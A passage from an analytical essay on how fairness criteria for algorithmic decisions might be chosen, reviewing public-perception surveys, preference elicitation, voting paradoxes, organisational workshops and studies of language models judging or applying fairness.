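The law school data show why a good recommendation is difficult. If a school uses the predictions to offer extra teaching to students who are likely to fail, its worst mistake is to overlook someone who needed help, but if it uses them to reject applicants, the worst mistake is to turn away someone who would have passed. The data are the same in both cases and do not record what the school intends to do. Unless the user explains this, the language model's recommendation is a guess. Rodolfa and colleagues make the more general point that nobody can learn the correct definition of fairness from data.

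Another problem with the income data is that it is hard to say what decision would depend on predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000, and therefore which mistakes would matter. The data appear in seven of the nine earlier studies that Weerts and colleagues list, largely because they are easy to get. Weerts and colleagues refuse to endorse such benchmarks as evidence of progress in fairness.

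### Testing a recommendation

Researchers could test the software for clearly wrong recommendations. They could describe a firm whose records of who was qualified come from one openly prejudiced manager, and see whether the software still recommends equalised odds. They could also change one detail of a case at a time. Swapping the names of the two groups should not change the recommendation, but changing the decision from who gets a training place to who goes to jail probably should. These tests need little more than a set of written cases, so FairAgent's developers could have run them.

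A comparison of the software's recommendations with experts' choices would be harder to interpret. If six experts out of ten prefer one criterion and four prefer another, a recommendation that matches either group's choice proves little. If the software recommends a third criterion that all ten reject, something has probably gone wrong. Researchers would therefore need to report how often the experts agree with one another.

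A third kind of evidence would come from using the recommended criterion. A bank could follow its borrowers for five years under that criterion and count repayments and defaults. This could show that the criterion had failed to do what its supporters expected, but not how many extra defaults are acceptable in exchange for more loans.

All of this evidence is better for identifying bad recommendations than for proving one right. This is less of a drawback than it sounds, because the same is true of evidence about human advisers' recommendations.

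### Help for teams without experts

A charity with two programmers is unlikely to employ a fairness specialist. Without a tool that recommends a criterion, it may train the most accurate model it can and test only its accuracy. Weerts and colleagues report that organisations sometimes deploy systems without considering fairness, because they lack the knowledge. An imperfect recommendation that such a team can question is probably better than none.

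Testing can also improve on existing practice. Saleiro and colleagues audited a model that predicted which HIV clinic patients would drop out of care, and compared it with a rule meant to imitate clinicians' judgement. The false omission rate under the rule was 10.7% for white patients and 7.7% for African Americans. Under the model, it fell to 8.6% and 7.2%, which narrowed the gap from 3.0 percentage points to 1.4.

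The other advantage is a record of the reasons. Ruf and Detyniecki (2021) propose in *Explaining How Your AI System is Fair* that organisations publish the path they took through a decision tree, with a note explaining each answer. Their example is a rapid Covid-19 test that uses AI and may be less accurate for some age groups. The developers would answer yes to the question about reliable records and note that a slower laboratory test can confirm who has the virus. A patient who disagreed would know which step to dispute. If Amsterdam had published such a record, the Participation Council could have objected to the answer about labels without first learning how the model worked.

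A record is less valuable if a language model drafted the reasons and nobody at the organisation thought about them. This is a risk because people often accept what a tool proposes. The record can also mislead if the team first found out which criterion its system satisfies and then gave the answers that lead to that criterion.

Answering the questions before seeing any results would prevent this. Rodolfa and colleagues advise nearly the opposite, because people find it easier to agree about fairness when they can see what each option would do than when they discuss it in the abstract. A team could combine the two by writing down its first answers, looking at the results, and recording any answers it then changed. The hiring firm's record would then show whether the firm had favoured demographic parity until it learned that its system failed that test.

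## Deriving a criterion from people's judgements

A firm that uses a decision tree has to answer the tree's questions itself. It could instead ask the public, or the people its system affects, and let software work out a criterion from their answers. The software could do this without a built-in view of fairness if it had a reliable way to find out what people think and they agreed enough to settle the choice.

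### Two surveys with different answers

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, looked for the formal criterion that best matches ordinary people's judgements. They recruited 100 people for a scenario about predicting crime and 100 for one about predicting skin cancer through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. Each question showed ten imaginary people of different races and sexes, their actual outcomes, and the predictions of two equally accurate algorithms. Participants said which algorithm they thought was more discriminatory.

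A program chose each participant's questions from 9,262 possible ones to distinguish quickly between four criteria: demographic parity, equal accuracy, equal false negative rates and equal false discovery rates (which amounts to predictive parity). After at most 20 questions, it matched 80% of participants to demographic parity in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. Most of the other participants matched none of the four. The researchers had expected the most common match to be equal error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer.

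Demographic parity may have matched the most participants' choices partly because it is the easiest of the four criteria to check, since it requires looking only at the predictions. One participant explained a choice by writing, "It expected only black females to reoffend." Srivastava and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 20 people per scenario and displayed the gaps for every criterion. Demographic parity still matched the choices of 17 of the 20 people in the crime scenario but only 9 of the 20 in the cancer scenario, so their statement that it captured the majority's choices holds only for crime.

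Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, asked about individuals instead of groups. In their scenario, two people each want a $50,000 loan, but the loan officer has only $50,000 to lend. Participants rated three ways of dividing the money: giving it all to the person with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, or splitting it in proportion to the two rates. With rates of 70% and 40%, the proportional split gives about $31,800 to the person with the higher rate and $18,200 to the other.

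In the first study, 200 people rated the proportional split fairer than the equal one, whether the repayment rates were close (55% and 50%) or far apart (100% and 20%). They also preferred it to giving everything to the better candidate, except when the rates were very far apart. In the second study, 1,800 people also learned each candidate's race, and the proportional split again did best overall. But when the rates were far apart, participants rated giving everything to the better candidate above an equal split only if that candidate was black. Saxena and colleagues read this as some support for affirmative action.

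The two surveys do not strictly contradict each other, because one was about harmful predictions for groups and the other about dividing a benefit between two people. But they support conflicting rules for software. Suppose the invented hiring firm, whose groups have base rates of 50% and 20%, had money for training its applicants. Dividing it in proportion to each applicant's true chance of being qualified would give Group A two and a half times as much per person as Group B. The counterpart of demographic parity would give both groups the same amount per person.

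### What later surveys found

Later studies have produced less clear results. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) asked people about a medical prediction tool, with surgeons' decisions as the standard of comparison. For race, participants gave a weight of only 0.14 to the family of criteria that includes demographic parity, compared with 0.44 for the equalised odds family and 0.42 for the predictive parity family. For gender, the weights were much closer together, at 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025) sorted people's preferences about a job-matching system into five clusters. Only one cluster tended to prioritise the ratio of selection rates, and two had no particular preference for any fairness metric.

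People's judgements of fairness also depend on what they know about the groups. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 85 people about software that detects cancer. In a sample question, a model trained only on Race A is 88% accurate and one trained only on Race B is 78% accurate. Participants then rated three systems trained on both groups: one with 88% accuracy for everyone, one with 83% for everyone, and one that kept the gap of 88% and 78%. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they saw no difference between the groups' separate models, but when they saw one, they often judged it fairer to keep the gap.

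That verdict is strange, because in the sample question the system with the gap is as good as the first system for Race A and worse for Race B. Some participants may have been judging which result was realistic rather than which was fair. Tong and colleagues recruited mainly through an engineering department, student dormitories and data science groups on LinkedIn, so many participants probably knew that equal accuracy can be hard to achieve.

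All these surveys asked people to choose from fixed options. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, gave 26 people without AI expertise more freedom. Each participant used a prototype tool to assess a credit-rating system, choosing which characteristics to protect, which metric to apply to each one and how large a gap to accept. They wanted to protect many characteristics that discrimination law does not cover, used different metrics for different characteristics, and set stricter limits than experts usually do. Some preferred to design their own metric. *On Learning and Enforcing Latent Assessment Models using Binary Feedback* (2022), which reports an earlier experiment with descriptions of defendants, found that demographic parity fitted more people's judgements than the other criteria did, but more than 60% of participants favoured none of the group criteria on offer.

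This research has not found a stable public preference among fairness criteria, perhaps partly because many people's ideas of fairness do not match any standard criterion. A program could still adopt whichever criterion got the most votes in a particular survey.

### From pairs of people to a classifier

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2019) think people often cannot define fairness but can recognise it in particular cases. They therefore ask for judgements about pairs of individuals and turn the answers into constraints on a classifier, rather than choosing from a set of existing criteria.

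One sample question shows two men charged with felonies. The first is white, 25 years old and has six earlier offences. The second is black, 29 years old and has ten. In the general method, a participant can say that the classifier should treat the two alike, treat the first at least as well as the second, or treat the second at least as well as the first, or that there should be no constraint.

Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives person $x$ the favourable prediction. If a participant says that person $j$ deserves treatment at least as good as person $i$, the classifier has to satisfy

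$$h(x_i) - h(x_j) \le \gamma + \alpha_{ij}$$

Here $\gamma$ is a gap small enough to ignore and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the violation beyond it. "Treat them alike" produces two such constraints, one in each direction. If the white defendant's chance of a favourable prediction is 0.5, the black defendant's is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the violation is 0.1.

Participants may contradict one another, so the method gives each constraint a weight $w_{ij}$, the share of participants who asked for it. If half of them did, the violation of 0.1 counts as 0.05. The average over the set $A$ of pairs in the questions must stay within a budget $\eta$:

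$$\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij} \le \eta$$

The software then looks for the most accurate classifier within these limits. One part of the program produces a classifier, and another raises the penalty on each constraint that the classifier breaks. The program repeats these steps many times, and the final system chooses at random among the classifiers produced. Jung and colleagues prove that the result is close to the best available if the program can solve an ordinary classification problem at each step. They also prove that, with enough data, the classifier will follow people's judgements about new pairs nearly as well as it does for the pairs they judged.

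To try this out, the researchers showed 43 undergraduates 50 random pairs of defendants each from the COMPAS data and asked only whether the two should get equal treatment. The students produced 1,432 constraints, about 33 each. Without any constraints, the best classifier was wrong 32% of the time. Some students' constraints reduced accuracy only slightly, while with others' the software could do no better than a mixture of its best classifier and random guessing. Even among students who had set about 16 constraints each, the error rates differed by nearly 8 percentage points.

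Jung and colleagues then pooled all the constraints and used software to select which to relax. It reached the unconstrained error rate while violating the average constraint by about 25%, which they take to mean that roughly a quarter of the constraints caused all the difficulty. The result is encouraging for accuracy, but the software relaxed the constraints that would have reduced accuracy most. Those may be the ones that matter most, since requiring equal treatment reduces accuracy most where it would change the most decisions.

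The alternative is to learn the similarity measure $d$ that Dwork and colleagues' individual fairness requires. Jung and colleagues cite work by Ilvento, whose method relies mainly on comparison questions because people find it hard to put a number on how similar two applicants are. A learned measure covers every pair, and officials could publish it. But it is symmetrical, so it cannot represent the view that one person should do at least as well as another. It also has to be consistent, and people's answers often aren't.

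Neither method requires anyone to name a criterion such as equalised odds. With Jung and colleagues' method, a city could say that its classifier respects most of what a panel asked for, but it might have no principle to offer a resident who asked for one. *A Human-in-the-loop Framework to Construct Context-aware Mathematical Notions of Outcome Fairness*, from the same year, aims to fill this gap by using pairwise questions to build a new mathematical definition of fairness for a particular context.

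### Models that vote on food donations

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, went further and used models of people's preferences to cast votes. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers collect surplus food from shops and deliver it to organisations such as food pantries. Its staff chose the recipients by hand, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity had to weigh need against distance, because sending food to the neediest recipients could mean longer drives for volunteers.

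The researchers built 23 models of the people involved: staff, volunteers, donors and workers at recipient organisations. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. Software used the answers to estimate how much weight each person gave to travel time, poverty, the date of the last donation and other factors. Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, then chose between the model based on those rules and the one estimated from their answers.

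When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the possible recipients. The software combines the rankings with the Borda rule, which gives a voter's first choice among $m$ options $m-1$ points, the second $m-2$, and so on, down to zero for the last. A dispatcher sees the twelve recipients with the most points and makes the final decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the system on records of 1,760 past donations. On the Gini index, which measures inequality from 0 to 100, the system's decisions scored 42 and the staff's scored 68. The system also sent donations to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%, and reduced the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The simulation could not test whether volunteers would have accepted the trips, but it does show that a system built from people's judgements can improve on the same organisation's existing decisions.

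*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests a similar vote for AI systems that combine models from many contributors, but does not carry one out.

### When majorities go round in a circle

The charity's models vote on recipients, but the same method could rank fairness criteria. Suppose that 100 residents, or models of them, rank three criteria as follows:

| | 40 residents | 35 residents | 25 residents |
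|---|---|---|---|
| First | Demographic parity | Equalised odds | Predictive parity |
| Second | Equalised odds | Predictive parity | Demographic parity |
| Third | Predictive parity | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |

Residents prefer demographic parity to equalised odds by 65 to 35, equalised odds to predictive parity by 75 to 25, and predictive parity to demographic parity by 60 to 40. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each resident has a consistent ranking. Whichever criterion the city adopts, most residents would prefer a particular alternative.

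The outcome therefore depends on the procedure. If the city counts only first choices, demographic parity wins with 40 votes. Under the Borda rule, equalised odds wins with 110 points, against 105 for demographic parity and 85 for predictive parity. If the city votes between two criteria and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so an official who sets the order of the votes can choose the result.

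The Borda rule always produces a result, but removing a losing option can change the winner. If the city drops predictive parity, which came last, demographic parity beats equalised odds, the original winner, by 65 points to 35.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids all such problems. Suppose there are at least three options, voters may rank them in any order, and the rule must always turn their rankings into one consistent collective ranking. Arrow showed that no rule can then meet these three conditions together:

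- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective order of two options depends only on how voters rank those two.
- No single voter's ranking always decides the result.

Majority voting fails to give a consistent ranking in the example, and the Borda rule breaks the second condition.

The theorem shows that software cannot derive a collective ranking from people's preferences neutrally, because its designer has to decide which condition to give up. It does not show that every result is arbitrary or that cycles are common. If everyone had ranked demographic parity first, any sensible rule would have chosen it. Cycles cannot arise if all voters place the options along the same line and prefer those nearer to their own position. If that line runs from demographic parity through equalised odds to predictive parity, the 25 residents in the example break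 this pattern because they rank the middle option last.

The theorem applies to people as well as machines, since a city council that votes on three criteria can run into the same cycle. Asking residents to score the criteria instead of ranking them would avoid Arrow's assumptions, but someone would then have to decide whether one resident's eight out of ten means the same as another's.

### What Kiva's staff talked about

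Surveys and votes collect opinions people already have. Discussion can change those opinions and raise concerns the organisers did not think to ask about. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops at Kiva, a nonprofit through which individuals lend small sums, often $25, to borrowers around the world. Kiva's software recommends loans to lenders, which affects who gets funded.

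Nine employees from five departments took part between December 2024 and June 2025, in three groups that each met for two one-hour sessions. They had to design a page of search results and a personalised email that would be as fair as possible to borrowers or lenders. Then they picked the three factors that mattered most and discussed how to tell whether they had succeeded.

Some of their concerns were about distribution, such as whether certain borrowers' loans get funded more slowly. Others were about how Kiva treats people. Photographs help lenders see borrowers as human beings, but a large, clear picture of a smiling face may attract money for reasons unrelated to the loan. Employees also disagreed about how much Kiva should steer lenders. One suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as a farmers' market moves vendors between stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by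 telling lenders what was fair, and wanted lenders to be able to choose between using recommendations and searching for themselves.

Equal funding rates would not answer these concerns. Kiva could fund men and women at the same rate while using photographs that borrowers found degrading, or while hiding from lenders why they saw one loan and not another. The concerns can still be partly measured, and Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues propose tracking the emotion that photographs convey and the share of lenders who rely on recommendations. They want staff to use these figures to start discussions rather than combine them into a verdict.

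Each group agreed on three indicators, but nobody could predict how improving one would affect the others. One participant suggested giving each factor a weight and experimenting. No borrowers or lenders took part because of privacy, language and logistics, so employees spoke for them. The absence of borrowers is a serious gap in a discussion about their dignity, since they might not share the employees' view of a good photograph.

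### Unjust opinions and chosen voters

An obvious objection to all these methods is that people may approve of something unjust. For *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans which cases of biased behaviour by AI agents most deserved a review. Participants often considered whether a difference between groups seemed believable, and some judged this by their own stereotypes. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, but another considered it realistic, and software that learned from the second answer would pick up the stereotype.

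Srivastava and colleagues argue that the most appropriate criterion is the one that reflects people's idea of fairness in the context. Their survey cannot support this claim, because it measures what people think is fair, not whether they are right.

The other main objection is that the designer still decides whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Liberals made up 74% of Srivastava and colleagues' sample, but 33% of the American population by their figures. Jung and colleagues questioned students, not defendants, and said that nobody should base policy on the results. At 412 Food Rescue, the people who eat the food had no models. The participants proposed how much each group's vote should count, on average giving 46% to staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. Because there were three staff models and eight for recipient organisations, each staff member's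 model counted about five times as much as that of a worker at a recipient organisation.

The designer also chooses the options that people are asked to judge. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the case of algorithms that assign pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences can hold back social justice, and that participation should let people express more. Amsterdam's Participation Council wanted no model, and a survey of fairness criteria would have given it no option for that view. *The Right to AI* (2025) says it is contested whether this kind of participation shifts power or merely supports plans that others have already made.

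Defenders can reply that every democratic procedure faces both objections. Voters sometimes support unjust laws, and somebody always has to set the voting age, draw the districts and pick the voting rule. If these were good reasons to reject a criterion that software learned from residents, they would also be reasons to reject one that an elected council chose.

The reply works well for a city that adopts such a procedure openly, because residents could dispute the sample and the voting rule, courts could overturn an unlawful result, and the next council could start again. It works less well for a company that pays 200 strangers 20 cents each, as Saxena and colleagues did for their research, and adopts the most popular answer. The company would have none of the safeguards that make majority decisions acceptable to those who lose, and the survey would give it no more authority over the choice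 than it had before.

### Answers that depend on the question

People's answers also depend on how they are asked. When Srivastava and colleagues asked participants which of two equally accurate algorithms was more discriminatory, their answers mostly followed demographic parity. In a separate survey, participants chose the morally preferable of three algorithms, and they gave more weight to overall accuracy and less to equality when the stakes were high. The most accurate option was right for 89% of women and 99% of men, while the equal one was right for 86% of each. The equal option was therefore worse for women too, so participants who chose accuracy did not necessarily care less about women.

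*The Fairness Fair* (2023) adds that people's judgements of fairness often depend on whether they have a personal stake in the result. The participants in Srivastava and colleagues' experiments had no such stake, and the researchers acknowledge that this might have changed the answers.

Not every such change is a defect. Someone who stops insisting on equal accuracy after learning that one group's cancers are harder to detect may have learned something relevant. A change in judgement is more worrying when only the format of the question has changed, as happened with one of the charity's employees. Her scoring rule gave priority to poverty and income, but when she compared pairs of recipients, she thought of real deliveries and paid more attention to travel time. Software that used a single method would have recorded only one of these views.

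Lee and colleagues dealt with this by showing participants both models and the cases in which the models disagreed, and letting them choose. The employee chose the model learned from her comparisons because she decided that travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A man who worked for a recipient organisation chose the rule he had written, although it predicted only 76% of his answers to new questions and the learned model predicted 90%. A program that picked the model with the better predictions would have chosen the learned one for him, but he thought that a policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions.

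## Leaving the choice to a language model

Some software learns people's views of fairness from surveys or votes. A language model can instead read about a case and generate its own judgement of which outcome would be fairer. FairAgent uses this ability only to recommend a metric, which the user can reject. In other designs, the model's judgements take effect without a person approving each one.

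### Checking answers against written guidelines

*Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions* (Parziale, Pontillo and colleagues, 2027) describes a pipeline of three language models. The first model answers a user's question. The second, the judge, compares the answer with 15 written guidelines and labels it safe or unsafe. The judge receives only the answer and the guidelines, so the user's wording cannot affect its label. If the answer is unsafe, a third model revises it and the judge checks it again until it passes.

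The standard of fairness comes from OpenAI's usage policies and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. The researchers drew 25 guidelines from these documents and cut them to 15, but their editing changed the standard. They first summarised one of OpenAI's rules as forbidding judgements of people by "sensitive attributes or irrelevant personal traits", but the final guideline omits "irrelevant". Read literally, it forbids a job reference that praises a nurse's patience. The judge reported more violations of this guideline than of almost any other.

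Other guidelines leave the judge to decide what is unfair. One forbids "unfair restrictions" on access to jobs and health care without saying which restrictions are unfair. The pipeline therefore selects partly by rule and partly by judgement.

Parziale and colleagues tested it on 262 prompts that they had selected for provoking biased answers. They used two models, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, in all eight possible combinations of the three roles. These are the violations that each judge recorded:

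| Model that answers | Model that revises | GPT-4o mini as judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini | 621 | 398 |
| GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 613 | 368 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | 1,763 | 445 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 675 | 221 |

Parziale and colleagues suggest that GPT judges Claude's answers especially strictly. That fits the third row, but GPT-4o mini recorded more violations than Claude in every row, including those where it judged its own answers. It seems to be the stricter judge in general. Both judges had the same 15 guidelines, so the guidelines alone did not determine how strictly the answers were judged.

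Every answer eventually passed, in one case after 144 rounds. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the loop stopped only when the judge passed the answer, and the researchers don't report having people check the final answers.

The pipeline also can't apply any of the group criteria, because the judge reads one answer at a time. Suppose the invented hiring firm used it to check 118 rejection letters. Each letter might be polite and free of stereotypes, but none would show that the firm had selected 50% of Group A and 32% of Group B.

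### Scoring the reasoning behind a decision

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) assesses the fairness of a model's reasoning instead of its final answer. A language model can write out its reasoning before it decides, and developers often improve accuracy by having it do this many times and taking the majority decision. But if many of these chains of reasoning rely on a stereotype, the majority decision may too. A second model, called a fairness reward model, therefore scores each step of the reasoning for fairness, and fairer chains count for more when the decisions are combined.

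To train one, the researchers had four Llama models answer about 4,400 questions from a test of social bias, which produced 255,000 steps of reasoning. GPT-4o-mini labelled each step as biased or unbiased, and a small model learned to predict these labels. When a new case arrives, a language model writes 32 chains. The score $r_k$ of chain $k$ is the average of its steps' scores, each between 0 and 1, and the chain's weight in the vote is

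$$w_k = \frac{\exp(r_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(r_j/\tau)}$$

The temperature $\tau$ sets how much fairness counts. In one example that uses the COMPAS data, a chain that treats race as neutral scores 0.931 and leads to a prediction that the defendant is low-risk. Another chain cites the defendant's race, scores 0.699 and leads to a prediction that he is high-risk. The first chain counts 1.3 times as much as the second at a temperature of 0.8, and 3.2 times as much at 0.2. At 0.01, the second chain hardly counts. Someone has to choose the temperature, and Hall and colleagues used 0.2 for Llama models and 0.01 for a model from Mistral.

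Fairness here depends on what GPT-4o-mini classifies as a stereotype. To check its labels, three of the researchers each labelled 100 steps. They agreed with one another 88% of the time and with GPT-4o-mini 75% of the time. Hall and colleagues call this substantial agreement, which is generous. GPT-4o-mini labelled 79% of all the steps unbiased, and two people assigning labels at random in that proportion would agree 67% of the time.

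The results are better than these labels suggest. On the COMPAS data, the gap in false positive rates between black and white defendants fell by 25% to 75%, with no significant loss of accuracy. When the system moderated online comments, the gaps by religion and sexual orientation shrank by up to 40%, and accuracy rose by about four percentage points. The largest gap, between comments that mention Muslims and those that mention Christians, started above 60 points and fell by more than ten, so most of it remained. With the Mistral model, the gap in true positive rates on COMPAS was larger than under simple majority voting, although the overall departure from equalised odds was smaller.

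But Hall and colleagues chose equalised odds and equal opportunity as the tests of success. They did not report whether precision, the measure Northpointe wanted to be equal in the COMPAS dispute, became more or less equal. The reward model learned to spot stereotypes, and nothing in its training is relevant to whether a court should prefer equalised odds to predictive parity.

It also makes mistakes that a careful reader would not. GPT-4o-mini tended to label a step biased merely for mentioning a group, and the reward model gives every step equal weight. One chain that mentions a claim about race but reaches its conclusion on other grounds scores 0.744, while another that uses race to reach its conclusion scores 0.745. The score also doesn't measure factual accuracy. Of the two chains in the earlier example, the higher-scoring one describes the defendant as a juvenile, while the other gives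 his age as 21.

### How models divide things

Neither design shows which principle of fairness a model would pick if free to choose. Researchers have studied this mostly by asking models to divide goods. The criteria differ from those for classifiers, but they conflict in the same way. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) gives an example with two people and three goods (names added here). Ann values a bicycle at 45, a guitar at 20 and a camera at 35. Ben values them at 35, 40 and 25.

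| Ann gets | Ben gets | Value to Ann | Value to Ben | In its favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Bicycle | 35 | 35 | Both do equally well |
| Bicycle | Guitar | 45 | 40 | Neither envies the other |
| Bicycle | Guitar and camera | 45 | 65 | The worse-off person does as well as possible |
| Bicycle and camera | Guitar | 80 | 40 | The total is highest |

The first two divisions leave something unused. In the first, Ann and Ben do equally well, but Ann would rather have Ben's bicycle.

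Hosseini and Khanna gave ten such problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, 100 times each, and compared the models' answers with people's answers in a 2007 experiment. People often gave up some value to make everyone equally well off, but the models seldom did. In one problem, only one division was perfectly equal. About 33% of people proposed it, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did.

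When the researchers then offered a menu of four or five divisions, two of the models reversed their choices. GPT-4o now picked the perfectly equal division more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked it more than 70% in all but one. Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro still almost never did. A likely explanation is that the models could not find the equal division by themselves. They tended to hand out goods one at a time to whoever valued them most, and they made errors in comparing values, so their first answers may reflect their arithmetic more than any view of fairness.

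All four models are now old. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared newer ones, including GPT-5.6-Terra, with 150 people. Each participant played one of four pirates sharing ten items. For example, a pirate who values the whole treasure at 236 gets a trophy and a jacket worth 73 to him. That is more than a quarter of the total (59), but he may prefer another pirate's share. Some participants said whether their share was acceptable. Others chose whether to keep it or swap, and the researchers took keeping it as a sign that the participant found it fair.

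Models and people ranked the criteria in the same order, with freedom from envy at the top. But the models were stricter, and the most advanced ones almost never accepted shares that met only a weaker guarantee, while people accepted such shares about half the time. GPT-5.6-Terra matched individual people's answers 61% of the time, and Phi-4, a much smaller model, matched them 67% of the time. Every model took more than 80% of the swaps that helped both pirates, while people took fewer than half. A substantial fraction of people also made swaps that helped another pirate but left themselves worse off, which most of the models never did.

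A language model can do harm by applying a fairness criterion too strictly. Two heirs cannot split one house exactly, for example, so a model that rejected every imperfect division on their behalf could leave them with no agreement.

The principle that models prefer also varies with the subject. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, 208 invented cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case offered two defensible options that served different values. When one option served justice, every model chose it between 57% and 70% of the time. The models mostly favoured equal shares of a limited budget over priority for the sickest patients. By contrast, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several leading models put total welfare ahead of equal benefits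 when told to be fair.

A hospital that asks a model for the "fair" option could thus get equal shares, the greatest total benefit or freedom from envy, depending on the task. If the hospital already knows which criterion it wants, Cookson and colleagues recommend stating it as a mathematical objective and leaving out the word "fairness", because the word leads the model to mix in other ideas of fairness.

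### What happens when the wording changes

A model that chose a criterion for Amsterdam should choose the same one if an official reworded the same facts. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) tested this kind of consistency in *Incoherent by Design?*. They told three models to reason as followers of a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and asked each model three versions of a question about the same situation. Some of the situations set fairness against efficiency. The researchers turned the answers into logical statements and compared them in pairs. The share of pairs that contained a contradiction ranged from almost none to 78%.

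These were small open models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about today's leading systems. The versions differed in style but also slightly in the moral tension they described, so some of the changed answers may have been justified.

Zhao and colleagues report that, in their cases, the choices varied far more with who was making the decision than with which model was answering. For OpenAI's GPT models, the odds of choosing the option that respected a patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual was deciding as when a committee was. Zhao and colleagues call this an "authority bias", but the evidence for it is incomplete because they compared different cases instead of changing only the decision-maker within one case. A committee rationing a drug, for example, faces a different problem from a patient refusing one.

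Han and colleagues controlled their comparisons better, and found that the criterion a model used depended on what it had to decide. They read the reasoning of three open models. When a model was shown only its own share, it usually checked whether it had a quarter of the total. When it was shown every share and had to judge whether its own was acceptable, it more often checked for envy or a quarter share. When it could swap, it mostly calculated its own gain. Replacing the pirates with siblings or refugees made little difference.

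A welfare office could therefore get answers based on different criteria if it asks "Is this error rate acceptable for migrants?" or "Would you exchange this model for that one?", even though neither question names a criterion. Han and colleagues recommend that designers have the language model report the criterion it applied alongside its answer.

### Grading political even-handedness

AI companies already use models on a large scale to judge one kind of fairness, whether a chatbot answers political questions even-handedly. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each question has five versions, from liberal and emotionally charged to conservative and emotionally charged. GPT-5 grades every answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political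 opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a valid reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. Overall, the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier models.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) instead starts from the idea that a model should treat opposing requests alike. The test contains 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to argue for the Democrats' health policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge the other side, and whether the model refused. On equal helpfulness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 scored 96%, two Claude models scored 95% and 94%, GPT-5 scored 89% and Llama 4 scored 66%.

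The two definitions can give different results. Suppose a chatbot answers an angry liberal with an angrier liberal speech, and an angry conservative with an equally angry conservative one. It has treated them alike, so it could do well on Anthropic's main measure, but on OpenAI's test it would lose points both times for amplifying the user's view.

Even within Anthropic's test, the ranking depends on the measure. Llama 4 came last on even-handedness but was among the four models that most often acknowledged opposing views. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came first on even-handedness, was not among those four. A third definition of bias is whatever slant users perceive. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, reports a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models.

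Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias. It also reports that its grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on 85%. This is good evidence that models can apply a written standard consistently, but it doesn't support the standard itself, since both models were following Anthropic's instructions.

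### Whether a model would choose better than officials

There is a serious case for letting a model choose the criterion. The welfare official who chooses now may never have read Chouldechova's proof, the lending simulations or the European case law, and may choose with their own career in mind. A current model has no career and can draw on all three sources within minutes.

Some evidence also suggests that a model would be more consistent than people. In Han and colleagues' experiment, people accepted their share 73% of the time when asked whether it was acceptable, but only 31% of the time when they could swap. GPT-5.6-Terra's rates were 30% and 26%.

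However, a model can be consistent without judging well. GPT-5.6-Terra was consistent because it rejected most shares however the question was put. The people may not have been inconsistent, because a diner can find her soup acceptable and still swap it for her friend's pasta. DeepSeek-R1, also an advanced model, was inconsistent. It accepted 25% of shares in one format and 46% in the other, the reverse of the human pattern.

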